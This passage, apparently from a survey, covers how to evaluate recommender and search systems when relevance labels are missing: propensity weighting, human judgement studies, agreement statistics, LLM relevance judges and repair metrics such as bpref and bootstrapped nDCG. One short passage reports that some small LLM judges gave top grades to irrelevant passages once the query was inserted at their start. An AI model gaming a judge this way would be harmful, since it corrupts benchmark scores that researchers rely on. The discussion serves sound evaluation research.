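Most datasets have no random ratings. *Inverse-propensity scoring* corrects the existing ones by giving more weight to the kinds of rating that rarely get recorded. The *propensity* of a pair is the probability that the dataset contains the user's rating of the item. Schnabel and colleagues estimate a system's true score as

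$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{U \cdot I}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

where *U* and *I* are the numbers of users and items, *P* is the propensity, and δ is what the pair contributes to the metric. A pair with a propensity of .05 appears in one dataset out of 20 on average, and when it does appear, it counts 20 times. The estimate is therefore right on average, provided that every propensity is correct and above zero.

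Schnabel and colleagues tested this on a MovieLens dataset. They used a model to fill in every rating, so they knew the true scores. They then revealed 5% of the ratings, making a one-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a four- or five-star one. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The table gives the average error in stars.

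| Predictions | True error | Average over observed ratings | With propensity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars for one-star films | .102 | .011 | .102 |
| Five stars for four-star films | .026 | .173 | .026 |

The plain average ranked the worse predictions first because it included almost none of the films they got wrong. The weighted estimate gave the right order.

The drawback is that the weighted estimates can vary widely. In the example with the two film recommenders, each hit on a well-known film would count 2 and each hit on an obscure film 20. The expected scores would then equal the true ones, .40 and .80. But most users would have no hidden rating for any of the four obscure films, and a single hit would give a user a precision@5 of 4, although precision cannot exceed 1. If all users were like the one in the example, estimating precision to within .05 would take about 120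 users for the popularity list and about 4,700 for the personalised system. Schnabel and colleagues also describe a version that divides by the sum of the weights, which often varies less but has a small bias.

Wrong propensities bring the original problem back. If researchers put the chance of a hidden rating for an obscure film at .10 instead of .05, both systems in the example would score .40. Schnabel and colleagues found that weighting with poorly estimated propensities never did worse than the plain average, but in their simulation the propensity depended only on the star rating. According to the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), how to check propensities for exposure bias is still an open problem. Tian and Ekstrand raise the more basic objection that if the old system never showed a user an item, the logs hold no information about whether the user would have liked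 it, and no weight can supply it.

### Tagging with very large label sets

The same correction became standard in *extreme multi-label classification*, where a program picks the few labels that apply to an item from a set that can contain millions. Tagging Wikipedia articles with categories is one example, and some recommendation tasks have the same form. Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2022), in *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification*, point out that Wikipedia has about 500,000 categories. At one second per category, checking one article against all of them would take almost six days. An editor has approved each category an article has, so wrong labels should be rare and missing ones common.

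Researchers in this field usually take propensities from a formula based on how often a label appears, with constants that its inventors fitted to one Wikipedia and one Amazon dataset. Schultheis and colleagues show that it can fail badly. On Amazon-670K, a product dataset, one system's corrected precision@1 was 326%. Researchers normally divide by the highest score any system could have achieved, which turns this into a normal-looking 30% and hides the problem. The formula also implies that copying the dataset enough times leaves no labels missing.

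It also assumes that a label is equally likely to be missing from every item. Editors will probably remember to tag an article about Italy as "Italy" if the word is in the title, but they may forget if it isn't. Keyword search biases the labels of search benchmarks in the same way.

Schultheis and colleagues compared ways of estimating propensities by turning Yahoo! R3 into a tagging task and measuring true precision on its random ratings. A classifier trained without correction had a precision@1 of 61%. Precision@1 was 66% with the standard formula, 49% with the formula refitted to the dataset, and 74% when each label's propensity was estimated directly from random ratings. The team therefore recommends collecting an unbiased test set, even a small one.

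*On the Necessity of World Knowledge for Mitigating Missing Labels in Extreme Classification* (Prakash, Saini and Yadav, 2024) also uses human annotations to evaluate a method that fills in missing labels with help from a small language model. In a live test on a search engine, the method raised ad click yield by 1.23%.

### Asking users for more judgements

A manual check of a recommender has to involve its users. An outside judge who reads someone's history can say whether a recommendation is plausible, but not whether that person would like it, because two people with similar histories may disagree about the same film. Smucker and Chamani cite evidence that outside assessors can work for films, but they had users judge the recommendations they received.

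They recruited people from the MovieLens website, ran 22 recommendation algorithms on their ratings and pooled the results. Watching every recommended film would have taken each person hundreds of hours, so participants instead saw the poster, plot summary and cast and rated their interest in watching it. Each judgement took an average of 20.3 seconds. The 51 participants who finished made 31,236 judgements, which took about three and a half hours each, and the study paid out just over 9,000 Canadian dollars.

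To isolate the effect of the labels, Smucker and Chamani ranked the 22 algorithms twice for the same 51 people, once using hidden ratings and once using the new judgements. Both rankings used nDCG@100 and counted films rated four stars or more as relevant. The popularity list, which recommends the most-rated films, fell from 11th place to 19th with the new judgements. The other algorithms moved by 2.2 places on average, and the top four stayed in the same order. An algorithm that ranks films by their average rating moved from well behind the popularity list to ahead of it. The usual test with hidden ratings therefore identified the best algorithms here, but it overrated the popularity list.

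The 51 participants, out of 360 people who originally signed up, are not typical users. They had rated 1,425 films on average, compared with 191 for a random sample of other users. The team also removed films with fewer than ten ratings before making recommendations, so systems get no credit under the new labels for finding the most obscure ones. The labels also record interest in a film, which is not the same as enjoying it. Rankings based on interest agreed closely with rankings based on ratings of four stars or more (a Kendall's tau of .96), but the ratings for films participants hadn't seen were only their predictions.

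### Asking a language model instead

In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero and Parapar (2026) replaced the users with a language model. The model first reads a user's past ratings and writes a description of their tastes, along with instructions for judging new items. It then rates the items in a pool of recommendations that the user has not rated. Otero and Parapar tested this on 500 MovieLens users.

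On films that users had rated themselves, the model's ratings were off by 0.6 to 1.1 stars on average, depending on the information it received. Despite these errors, the model's ratings and the users' own produced nearly the same ranking of systems, with a tau of at least .92.

Filling the gaps with the model's ratings changed the order of the systems more. Tau with the original ranking was between .77 and .82, so about a tenth of the pairs of systems swapped places. When the model was given both the description and the user's past ratings, the tau between a system's score and the popularity of its recommendations fell by about .20. When it was given only the past ratings, the results were mixed.

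Otero and Parapar interpret the weaker link as a reduction in popularity bias. That is plausible, but random labels would also weaken the link, and no user confirmed the new labels. The accuracy test covers only films that people had chosen to watch and rate, and those films are probably the easiest to predict.

The improvement did not appear on Goodbooks-10k, a dataset limited to 10,000 popular books. Filling in the missing labels there strengthened the link between nDCG and popularity in every version of the method, by .02 to .18. Otero and Parapar expected this, since every missing label in that dataset belongs to a popular book.

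### Do the usual tests agree with denser labels?

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, ran many versions of the hidden-ratings test, varying the length of the list, the rating that counts as relevant and the set of items a system could choose from. They measured how well each version's ranking of systems agreed with the ranking from denser labels, which were either Smucker and Chamani's judgements or KuaiRec's nearly complete data.

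The MovieLens comparison ranked 97 configurations of 45 recommendation models on both the usual test and denser labels. The highest tau between the two rankings was .43, when systems were ranked by their top 100 films, which means that about 28% of the pairs were in opposite orders. For the top ten, which is closer to what a user sees, the highest tau for films that participants were very interested in was .29. The model that did best on the denser labels came no higher than 23rd in any version of the usual test.

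The results on KuaiRec were worse. Tau was negative in every version, from −.17 to −.59, so the usual test put between 59% and 80% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with the half that random choice would get wrong.

The disagreement could have causes other than missing labels. Parajuli and colleagues treated the share of a video someone watched as a star rating, which may have hurt models designed for ratings. They also had to ignore the order in which people watched the videos. For MovieLens, the denser labels come from only 51 enthusiasts, while the usual test covered the wider dataset. When Smucker and Chamani kept the users the same, the top four algorithms didn't change rank, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference in users.

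The denser MovieLens labels also have gaps, because Smucker and Chamani's pool included only films that their 22 algorithms had recommended.

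## How reliable are human judges, and can language models replace them?

A manual check replaces gold labels with people's judgements, so its quality depends on how good those judgements are. Smucker and Chamani could ask participants about their own taste in films, but in search and question answering a judge usually has to guess what someone else wanted, and two careful judges often guess differently.

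### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two judges read the same 100 passages. They both mark 20 as relevant and both mark 60 as irrelevant, and each also accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80 passages, which sounds high. But each judge marks 30% of the passages as relevant, so two people who gave out labels at random in those proportions would agree on .30 × .30 + .70 × .70 = .58 of them. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this:

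$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{.80 - .58}{1 - .58} = .52$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The same 80% agreement can give a much lower κ when relevant passages are rare. If two judges each accept 10 of 100 passages but none in common, they still agree on the 80 they both reject, and their κ is −.11.

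*Fleiss' kappa* makes the same correction for three or more judges, using the share of judge pairs that agree on each item. For graded labels, a weighted κ penalises a gap of two grades more than a gap of one. By a common convention, values from .21 to .40 are fair, .41 to .60 moderate and .61 to .80 substantial. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal search in Brazil, uses this convention.

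Judges agree more easily about facts than about relevance, because they can look facts up. Kamalloo and colleagues' two judges, for example, differed on only about one answer in seven. Relevance depends on the searcher's purpose, which a short query rarely states. Older TREC collections came with a paragraph describing what the searcher needed, but many newer ones, including the Deep Learning collections, have only the query. Assessors must also decide how relevant a passage is, and the same assessor may judge it differently a second time. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which assessors who saw a document again repeated their first label only 52% of the time.

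### Re-judging TREC 2019

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such disagreement in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. Eight retrieval researchers re-judged passages from the TREC 2019 Deep Learning collection, with two researchers judging each of the 43 queries. They read every passage that NIST's assessor had graded as at least related to the query, plus a sample of the irrelevant ones. They did not see the original grades and could look up background only through a search engine chosen to avoid revealing them.

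Agreement among the NIST assessor and the two new assessors, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between .17 and .28 on the collection's four grades, depending on the group of assessors. It rose to between .31 and .44 when the team reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant. The two new assessors agreed with each other more than with the NIST assessor, and they tended to give lower grades.

Many disagreements came from different readings of the query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other rejected nearly every passage, imagining a medical reader who wanted only the specific types of this speech disorder. Their agreement on that query was κ = .06. Two assessors who read a query the same way could still differ on the lower grades. Both thought someone asking whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in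 "main paris" wanted distances or travel times, but they disagreed about passages that mentioned the airport without giving either. For "do goldfish grow", some passages answered the question but called the fish "it" or "they", and assessors disagreed on whether to count them.

Despite all this, the ranking of systems hardly changed. The team drew one of the three assessors' labels at random for each query, rescored the systems, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average Kendall's tau with the official ranking was .90, or .88 with only the new assessors' labels, so 5% to 6% of system pairs changed order. A strict assessor lowers every system's score on a query, and differences between assessors largely cancel out over 43 queries.

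The ranking was less stable for rerankers that are large language models or that learned from one. GPT-4o fell significantly in rank under the new labels when it reordered BM25's results. Parry and colleagues suspect that some models have become fitted to the original assessors' preferences, because researchers have used this collection for years to choose and train systems. Their data can't separate this from other causes, and they attribute GPT-4o's fall mainly to its sensitivity to the order of the passages it receives.

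The team also estimated a reasonable upper limit on scores by treating the new assessors as a search system. They sorted each query's passages by the new assessors' average grade and scored this ranking against NIST's labels. Its nDCG@10 was .81 ± .05, and the best rerankers already reach .78 to .80. The human ranking had an advantage because it covered only a small set that included every passage NIST had found relevant, while a retrieval system has to find those passages among 8.8 million.

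The .81 isn't a hard limit. Averaging two assessors' grades worked better than taking the lower (.76) or the higher (.79), so averaging more assessors' grades might work even better. But a system that scored well above .81 would probably be matching the preferences of NIST's particular assessors, which is of little use to anyone else.

### What a "true" score means

If competent judges disagree, a system's true score depends on who judges it and what instructions they follow. In the Brazilian study, four legal experts judged nearly the same documents, and the share each called fully relevant ranged from 15% to 26%. A precision figure based on one expert's labels could differ greatly from one based on another's.

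The sampling error of a manual check does not include this variation between judges. In the worked example, half of a system's answers match a gold label. A judge who accepts 40% of the rest gives an estimate of .70, and a judge who accepts 50% gives .75. Reading more answers narrows the confidence interval around each estimate but does not close the gap between them. Researchers can show the size of this gap by having at least two people judge each sampled item, then reporting κ and the estimate under each judge. Judge variation affects comparisons between systems less if the same judges read every system's outputs.

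### How a manual check can inflate a score

When judges read only the outputs that the benchmark marked wrong, every output they accept raises the score, even if they accept it by mistake. Three features of a check make these mistakes more likely.

A lenient standard raises scores. If judges in the worked example accepted all the correct answers and also 10% of the wrong ones, the estimate would rise from .70 to .73. Leniency also narrows the gap between systems, because a weaker system has more wrong answers that judges might accept. The strict and loose ratings in the EfficientQA competition showed that the choice of standard can matter more than the judges' mistakes. Researchers can guard against this by writing down the standard, with borderline examples, before anyone reads an output, and by reporting strict and loose results separately. They can also mix in items that are almost certainly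 wrong to check whether the judges keep to the standard.

Another problem is that the people who built a system often judge it, as with Rank1 and the AmbigQA system. Without a second set of verdicts from outsiders, it is hard to tell how much this adds to the score. It is safer to recruit judges with no stake in the result and give them the outputs of all the systems in random order. Publishing the individual verdicts lets other people check them.

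Judges may also see the system's answer or a proposed label before forming their own view. Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier dataset of Brazilian court decisions, for which a legal expert reviewed labels a language model had assigned. The expert agreed with the model throughout, and the dataset's creators warned that reviewing labels invites confirmation bias. When the four experts in Fernandes and colleagues' own study labelled documents from scratch, their κ with language models was only .32 to .53. The documents and models differed, so the comparison is rough.

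To avoid this, judges can write down the answers they would accept, or what they think the searcher wanted, before they see any output. Any existing labels should stay hidden. This is harder for search because, as Parry and colleagues point out, the retrieved passages can shape a judge's idea of what the query meant.

### Early language-model judges

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so researchers began to ask whether language models could supply the missing ones. *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation* (MacAvaney and Soldaini, 2023) starts from a single labelled passage per query, as in MS MARCO. The labelled passage was the first relevant one in a BM25 ranking, and a model estimated whether each unjudged passage was as relevant.

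The models were poor at finding all the relevant passages, so MacAvaney and Soldaini advised against using them to estimate recall. But the models' relevance estimates were good enough to rank systems. MacAvaney and Soldaini used tau to measure agreement with the ranking under the full human labels on three TREC Deep Learning collections. Tau was between −.20 and .44 when they counted unjudged passages as irrelevant, and between .87 and .92 when they used estimates from their best method, which used the language model Flan-T5.

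Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft had GPT-4 label 3,000 query-document pairs from a TREC collection. They tried 32 versions of the instructions, and agreement with TREC's assessors (κ) ranged from .20 to .64. Asking the model to rate a document's topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall label helped most, while telling it to simulate several judges made the labels worse. The team then reworded the best version 42 times, and κ varied between .50 and .72 with no obvious reason for the differences. Studies in which people re-judged TREC documents had found κ from .24 to .58, so GPT-4 could match people or do much worse, depending on the prompt.

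The team also compared GPT-4 with people on Bing searches, using the searchers' own feedback as the reference. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowdworkers, at a twentieth of the cost, while Microsoft's employees were 24% more accurate than the crowdworkers. The searchers' feedback had guided the choice of model and instructions. Bing still has people relabel a sample every week.

In *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation* (2024), Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin deleted 90% of the relevant labels from three TREC collections and had language models replace them. Tau with the original ranking was .92 to .93 for GPT-3.5 and .86 to .89 for the smaller Vicuña-7B, compared with .51 to .72 when documents with deleted labels counted as irrelevant.

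This test was too easy in one respect. The researchers deleted only labels of passages that people had graded as at least related to the query, so a model that accepted every passage would have lost little. In practice, the unlabelled passages include both relevant and irrelevant ones, and the model has to tell them apart.

### Language models against NIST's assessors in 2025

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report a larger comparison in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. The track tests systems that retrieve passages and write an answer citing them. NIST's assessors judged the retrieved passages for 22 queries, each describing an information need in two or three sentences. A group of language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded passages for the same queries.

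The 46 retrieval runs scored similarly under both sets of labels. The best run had an nDCG@30 of .693 under NIST's labels and .676 under the models', and a BM25 run had .347 and .325. In the published scores, 41 of the 1,035 pairs of runs swap places, which gives a tau of about .92. The same ten runs lead both rankings, but 11 of the 45 pairs among them swap places, and tau is only about .51. With such close scores and only 22 queries, two panels of people might also disagree about the order. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which tau also fell to about .51 among the 20 best systems.

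Agreement on individual passages was much lower. Research teams submitted 36 sets of automatic labels on the track's five-grade scale. The best set, from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, matched NIST's grade 34% of the time, with a κ of .21. Another set matched 32% of the time, but its κ of .01 was hardly better than chance. GPT-5 matched 29% of the time, with a κ of .10.

Language models consistently graded the track's written answers more leniently than human assessors did. In one part of the evaluation, NIST's assessors and GPT-4.1 checked each answer against the same list of essential facts. All 20 runs that both judged scored higher with GPT-4.1, by 3 to 16 points and by about 9 on average. In another part, assessors and GPT-OSS 120B decided whether the cited passages supported each sentence. The model gave every run a higher score than the assessors did, by about 13 points on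 average and by 31 in one case.

Upadhyay and colleagues nevertheless describe GPT-OSS 120B as a reliable substitute for people when comparing whole runs, because it ranked the runs in a similar order. But its scores are too high to report as estimates of how often a system's citations are correct.

### Lenient judges and strict ones

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, grade passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections. The models graded 45% to 67% of the passages higher than NIST's assessors had, and 5% to 12% lower. When the models only had to say whether a passage was relevant, they overrated 19% to 45%. Ordinary disagreement between assessors can't easily explain this leniency, because Parry and colleagues' human assessors tended to give lower grades than NIST's on the 2019 collection.

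The models were also about as confident when they wrongly accepted a passage as when they were right. Some were easy to fool by inserting the query at the start of an irrelevant passage. Gemma 3, the most lenient of the four, usually gave these passages the top grade, but Mistral and Qwen were more resistant. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, automatic graders also accepted some answers that a language model had invented.

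Fernandes and colleagues found the same tendency in newer and larger models. They built NormasTCU, a collection of 14,469 legal documents from Brazil's federal audit court with 46 queries. Four experts graded 812 query-document pairs, and κ between pairs of experts was .55 to .73. Three language models, each with two sets of instructions, graded the same pairs. The experts marked 57% to 67% of their documents as irrelevant, and the models only 26% to 52%.

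The team then ranked 15 retrieval systems with each judge's labels and compared each ranking with the one from the experts' averaged labels. The table gives the range of Kendall's tau.

| Metric | Six language-model judges | Four experts, each alone |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@10 | .79 to .87 | .67 to .90 |
| Recall@10 | .77 to .85 | .16 to .92 |
| nDCG@10 | .81 to .92 | .54 to .94 |
| MRR | .83 to .94 | .77 to .92 |

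The language models' rankings of systems were closest to the experts' on MRR and nDCG. Precision and recall count every accepted document equally, so one wrong acceptance in the top ten adds .10 to a query's precision regardless of its position. Recall also has a small denominator, about 6.5 relevant documents per query, so a single error can change it considerably. The DeepSeek model was the least lenient judge but did not rank systems best, so a judge's leniency does not reliably predict how well it ranks them.

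The comparison with single experts looks better for the models than it should. The two experts with the lowest tau each left about 90 to 100 pairs ungraded, and scoring programs count ungraded pairs as irrelevant. The figures are also uncertain because they come from 46 queries and 15 systems, eight of which are versions of BM25.

Some models err in the opposite direction. Saha and colleagues tested three models on Wikipedia articles that human assessors had judged for 120 queries. The irrelevant articles in the next table are ones that retrieval systems had ranked near the top.

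| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% to 94% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% to 72% | 20% to 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% to 64% | 17% to 19% |

By the crossover formula, Llama's labels would overstate the precision of any system whose true precision is below about .9, which includes most systems. The crossover for the two GPT models is between .3 and .4, so their labels would understate the precision of a good retriever.

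Saha and colleagues also asked models to extract the relevant part of each article, and compared the extracts with the text human assessors had highlighted. On one set of queries, Llama extracted more than half of the article in about 80% of cases. GPT-4.1 mini was more precise, but both models did worse when the relevant text was in several places. A model can therefore correctly judge a document relevant without finding the part that makes it relevant.

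### When the judge is related to the retriever

Leniency distorts a comparison most when it favours one system. This can happen when the judge and the retriever are the same model, or when one was trained on the other's output, because both may wrongly score the same passages as relevant. The retriever then ranks these passages near the top and the judge labels them relevant. Researchers call this *circularity*.

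Suppose two retrievers each have a true precision of .60, but only one is related to the judge. The judge accepts 90% of the relevant passages from both. It also accepts 20% of the irrelevant passages from the unrelated retriever and 50% of those from the related one. The unrelated retriever scores .54 + .08 = .62, and the related one scores .54 + .20 = .74. Testing on more queries would not remove the difference. In the extreme case, a system that ranked passages by the judge's own scores would look nearly perfect, whatever people thought of its results.

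MacAvaney and Soldaini already noted this problem in 2023. They excluded methods that judge a passage from the query alone, because these could serve as rankers themselves and would favour any system that used them.

There is little direct evidence on how much an LLM judge favours passages that a related model ranks highly. In the 2025 RAG track, the organisers submitted a run that used a reranker based on Qwen3, and another version of Qwen3 was among the judges. The run came seventh under both NIST's labels and the models' labels. This suggests that the advantage was not large, but it is only one run, and the other judges came from different model families. Yu and colleagues also cite research that found LLM judges had no general preference for text written by language models, even by a model of the same family, but that is a separate question from whether they favour a related model's rankings.

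### Replace, keep or combine

Researchers who accept language models as judges mostly do so only for ranking systems. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend them for comparing whole runs. Fernandes and colleagues suggest them for nDCG and MRR when a project can afford only one human assessor, but advise against them for precision and recall. The case for language models is strong when systems differ a lot, because a tau of about .9 is close to what Parry and colleagues found between human assessors. It is weaker for the best few systems, which researchers usually most want to compare.

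Saha and colleagues argue that language models can greatly reduce the human work needed to build a benchmark but can't replace people as assessors. Thomas and colleagues, whose results favour automatic judges, still needed searchers' feedback to choose a good prompt. They conclude that reliable human labels become more important because the effect of a prompt's wording is unpredictable. Without such labels, someone using an LLM judge can't know whether it is as lenient as Llama or as strict as GPT-4o mini. Stronger models may make fewer errors, but people would still have to measure them.

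A third group divides the work between models and people. DREAM, the debate method behind the BRIDGE labels, sends a passage to people only when its two models disagree. A method from Saha and colleagues uses a few human labels to estimate how far to trust the model's score on each document, and sends people the documents with doubtful scores.

Both approaches depend on recognising which labels are doubtful. A model's confidence is a poor guide if, as Yu and colleagues found, it is just as high when the model is wrong. Disagreement between models is a better signal, but models can make the same mistake. In the Brazilian study, κ between LLM judges was .63 to .91, well above their agreement with the experts. If people see only the cases on which the models disagree, they will never correct the shared errors.

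So for each system, people also need to judge a separate random sample of the items on which the models agree. Prediction-powered inference can then use these samples to correct each system's score, and the main drawback of a lenient or related judge is that the researchers may need more human labels.

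## What can be repaired without judging every item?

Researchers who know that a benchmark has missing labels can change the metric, correct the label set, or report how much the gaps could matter. A new metric requires no new judgements, but it adds no information about the unjudged items and relies on an assumption about how good they are.

### Metrics that skip unjudged items

The current form of bpref, the metric from Buckley and Voorhees that ignores unjudged documents, is

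$$\text{bpref} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(1 - \frac{\min(n_r, R)}{\min(N, R)}\right)$$

*R* and *N* are the numbers of documents judged relevant and irrelevant for the query. The sum runs over the relevant documents *r* that the system retrieved, and *nᵣ* is the number of judged irrelevant documents ranked above *r*. A relevant document gets a full point if no judged irrelevant document is ranked above it.

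The term min(*N*, *R*) corrects a bug that Buckley (2005), in *bpref bug*, reported in trec_eval, the standard scoring program for TREC. For *N*, versions before 8.0 counted only the irrelevant documents that the system had retrieved. Suppose assessors judged six documents relevant and four irrelevant, and a system returns one of the irrelevant ones followed by four relevant ones. Its bpref should be .50, but the old program gave zero. The bug barely affected the usual lists of 1,000 documents. In one TREC track with lists of 20, however, the corrected scores were about 50% higher on average, so old and new bpref scores for short lists are not comparable.

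A *condensed list* is simpler. The researcher deletes every unjudged item from the ranking, moves the remaining items up, and applies an ordinary metric such as nDCG.

Neither bpref nor the condensed score penalises a system for returning bad documents that nobody has judged. A system could put ten random unjudged documents at the top of its list without changing either score. Buckley and Voorhees say that bpref is valid if, for a given system and rank, a relevant document is as likely to be in the pool as an irrelevant one. This may not hold for a good system of a new type.

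Both methods also require judged irrelevant items, which MS MARCO's development set lacks. Deleting every unlabelled passage would leave only the labelled one, so any system that retrieved it at any rank would get a perfect score for that query.

### One list, scored several ways

Suppose assessors judged 40 passages for a query and found four relevant. A retriever's first seven results are relevant, unjudged, irrelevant, unjudged, relevant, irrelevant and irrelevant. It misses the other two relevant passages.

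| Method | Treatment of the unjudged passages at ranks 2 and 4 | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Irrelevant | .54 |
| Condensed list | Deleted, so ranks 6 and 7 move into the top five | .59 |
| Upper bound, ideal list updated | Relevant, and added to the ideal list | .83 |
| Upper bound, ideal list unchanged | Relevant, but the ideal list still has four relevant passages | .96 |

The bpref of this list is .44, which is on a different scale from nDCG.

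If assessors judged the two passages and rejected both, the standard score of .54 would be right and the condensed score would be too high. If they accepted only the passage at rank 2, the true score would be .68, and both scores would be too low. The condensed list works best when the deleted items are about as good as the judged items that move up to replace them.

The two upper bounds differ because new relevant passages change nDCG's ideal list. If that list is updated for one system, its score can no longer be compared with the scores other systems got under the old labels. In *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*, Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues therefore keep the ideal list fixed and give the unjudged documents the best labels still available in the pool.

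Missing labels can also raise nDCG, so the standard score is not a true lower bound. If both unjudged passages were irrelevant but the corpus held one more relevant passage that nobody had found, the true score would be .47. Fröbe and colleagues show that bounds guaranteed to contain the true nDCG can be too wide to be useful. For a list of two results, one judged and one not, their bounds run from .09 to 1. In their experiments, the simpler bounds were rarely wrong, and then only by a little. Precision avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the rest of the corpus. For the five results here, precision@5 must lie between .40 and .80 if the existing labels are right.

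### Bootstrapped nDCG

Fröbe and colleagues' own method estimates how likely each score between the bounds is. For every query, a program does the following.

1. It draws a random relevance grade for each unjudged document in the top ten. The probability of a grade is the average of two shares, its share among all judged documents for the query and its share among the system's own judged results.
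2. It takes that label from a judged document that the system did not return, so the number of labels of each grade stays the same. If no label of that grade is left, it uses the next lower one available.
3. It calculates nDCG, then repeats the process 1,000 times.

The most frequent score is the estimate, and a high percentile of the scores, such as the 95th, is the upper bound.

In the example above, two of the system's three judged results in the top five are relevant (.67), as are four of the 40 judged passages (.10). The average of these rates is .38, so each unjudged passage has a 38% chance of counting as relevant. A single estimate would not show how much the score varies between draws. The most frequent score is .54, which comes up in 38% of draws, but the score reaches .96 in 15% of them.

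Fröbe and colleagues compared the methods on TREC-COVID, using three dense retrievers whose initially unjudged results people had later judged. The team had to rerun the retrievers, which is probably why the hole rates and scores differ somewhat from those Thakur and colleagues reported.

| Retriever | Hole@10 | Standard nDCG@10 | Condensed list | Bootstrapped | After judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
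| ANCE | 22.4% | .652 | .772 | .747 | .735 |
| ColBERT | 17.2% | .680 | .770 | .741 | .734 |
| TAS-B | 41.0% | .481 | .705 | .633 | .555 |

Bootstrapping came within about .01 of the true score for ANCE and ColBERT. For TAS-B it was .078 too high, no better than the standard score, which was .074 too low. The condensed-list score for TAS-B was .15 too high, which put TAS-B ahead of the best run from the first round of TREC-COVID. That run scored .679, far above TAS-B's true score.

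Condensed lists and bootstrapping overestimated TAS-B because its unjudged results were mostly bad. On the queries where 25% to 50% of its results were unjudged, the condensed list gave it a score of .875 and bootstrapping .847, compared with .597 once those results were judged. Both methods assume that a system's unjudged results resemble its judged ones, but many of TAS-B's unjudged results were probably the very short documents that it tends to return.

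Fröbe and colleagues also simulated missing labels on three older collections by removing the documents that only one research group had contributed to the pool. Kendall's tau with the ranking under complete labels averaged .83 for bootstrapping, .80 for the standard score and .77 for condensed lists. But on one collection, ClueWeb09, the standard score did best, at .82 against .72 for bootstrapping and .61 for condensed lists.

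Condensed lists are well regarded largely because of experiments that deleted labels at random. Sakai (2009), in *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, instead removed whole systems from the pool or made the pool shallower, which is closer to how labels go missing in practice. Under these conditions, condensed lists were not reliably better than the original metrics, although condensed average precision still generally beat bpref.

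### Judging a random sample of the pool

*Inferred average precision* (infAP) is a way to save judgements while building a benchmark. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, estimate average precision, the per-query score behind MAP, from a random sample of the pool. For a relevant document at rank *k*, the estimated precision is

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1 + d\,\frac{r+\varepsilon}{r+n+2\varepsilon}\right)$$

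where *d* is the number of higher-ranked documents that belong to the pool, and *r* and *n* are the numbers of those that assessors sampled and judged relevant and irrelevant. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If a relevant document is at rank 10, six of the nine documents above it are in the pool, and assessors sampled three of those and accepted two, its estimated precision is (1 + 6 × 2/3)/10, or .50.

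Yilmaz and Aslam tested this on TREC-8, the 1999 collection. With a tenth of the judgements, the typical error in a system's score was .027 for infAP and .148 for bpref. This comparison overstates infAP's advantage, because bpref is not meant to estimate average precision. The two measures were almost equal at ordering the systems, with a tau of .88 for both.

The formula counts every document outside the pool as irrelevant, so it can repair random gaps inside the pool but not the pool's bias. Fröbe and colleagues add that the method doesn't really work for a new system, because the documents that system retrieves had no defined probability of being in the original sample.

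### Correcting the labels

Labels can also improve without anyone judging the whole corpus. In the 2022 Deep Learning track, Craswell and colleagues grouped near-identical passages, had assessors judge one passage from each group, and copied its label to the rest. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) describes the same procedure. This reduces the number of judgements needed and gives a system credit for whichever copy it finds. But a system that returns five copies of a relevant passage then gets credit five times, unless researchers remove duplicates from the ranked lists, as Fröbe and colleagues did.

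This method assumes that the differences between copies don't matter. They do in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, where near-duplicates with specific facts changed were deliberately added. Merging those would label wrong documents as correct.

Organisers can also leave out queries that are too broad to label well. In 2022, Craswell and colleagues dropped a query if at least half of the first 100 judged passages were relevant. For the others, a program repeatedly used the judgements so far to suggest the 25 passages most likely to be relevant. The organisers accepted a query once assessors had judged at least 150 passages and found more than three, but fewer than 40%, to be relevant. This produced 76 queries with more complete labels, but the benchmark is now a weaker test of how systems handle broad queries.

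A third option is to replace a gold passage when judges prefer a newly found one, as Arabzadeh and colleagues did for MS MARCO. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) make this a routine part of evaluation in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, which has 500 questions about some 500,000 synthetic documents from a fictional company, including chat messages, emails and support tickets. They call the benchmark's gold labels "revisable hypotheses", because it is easier to check that a newly proposed document is relevant than to confirm that no better one exists.

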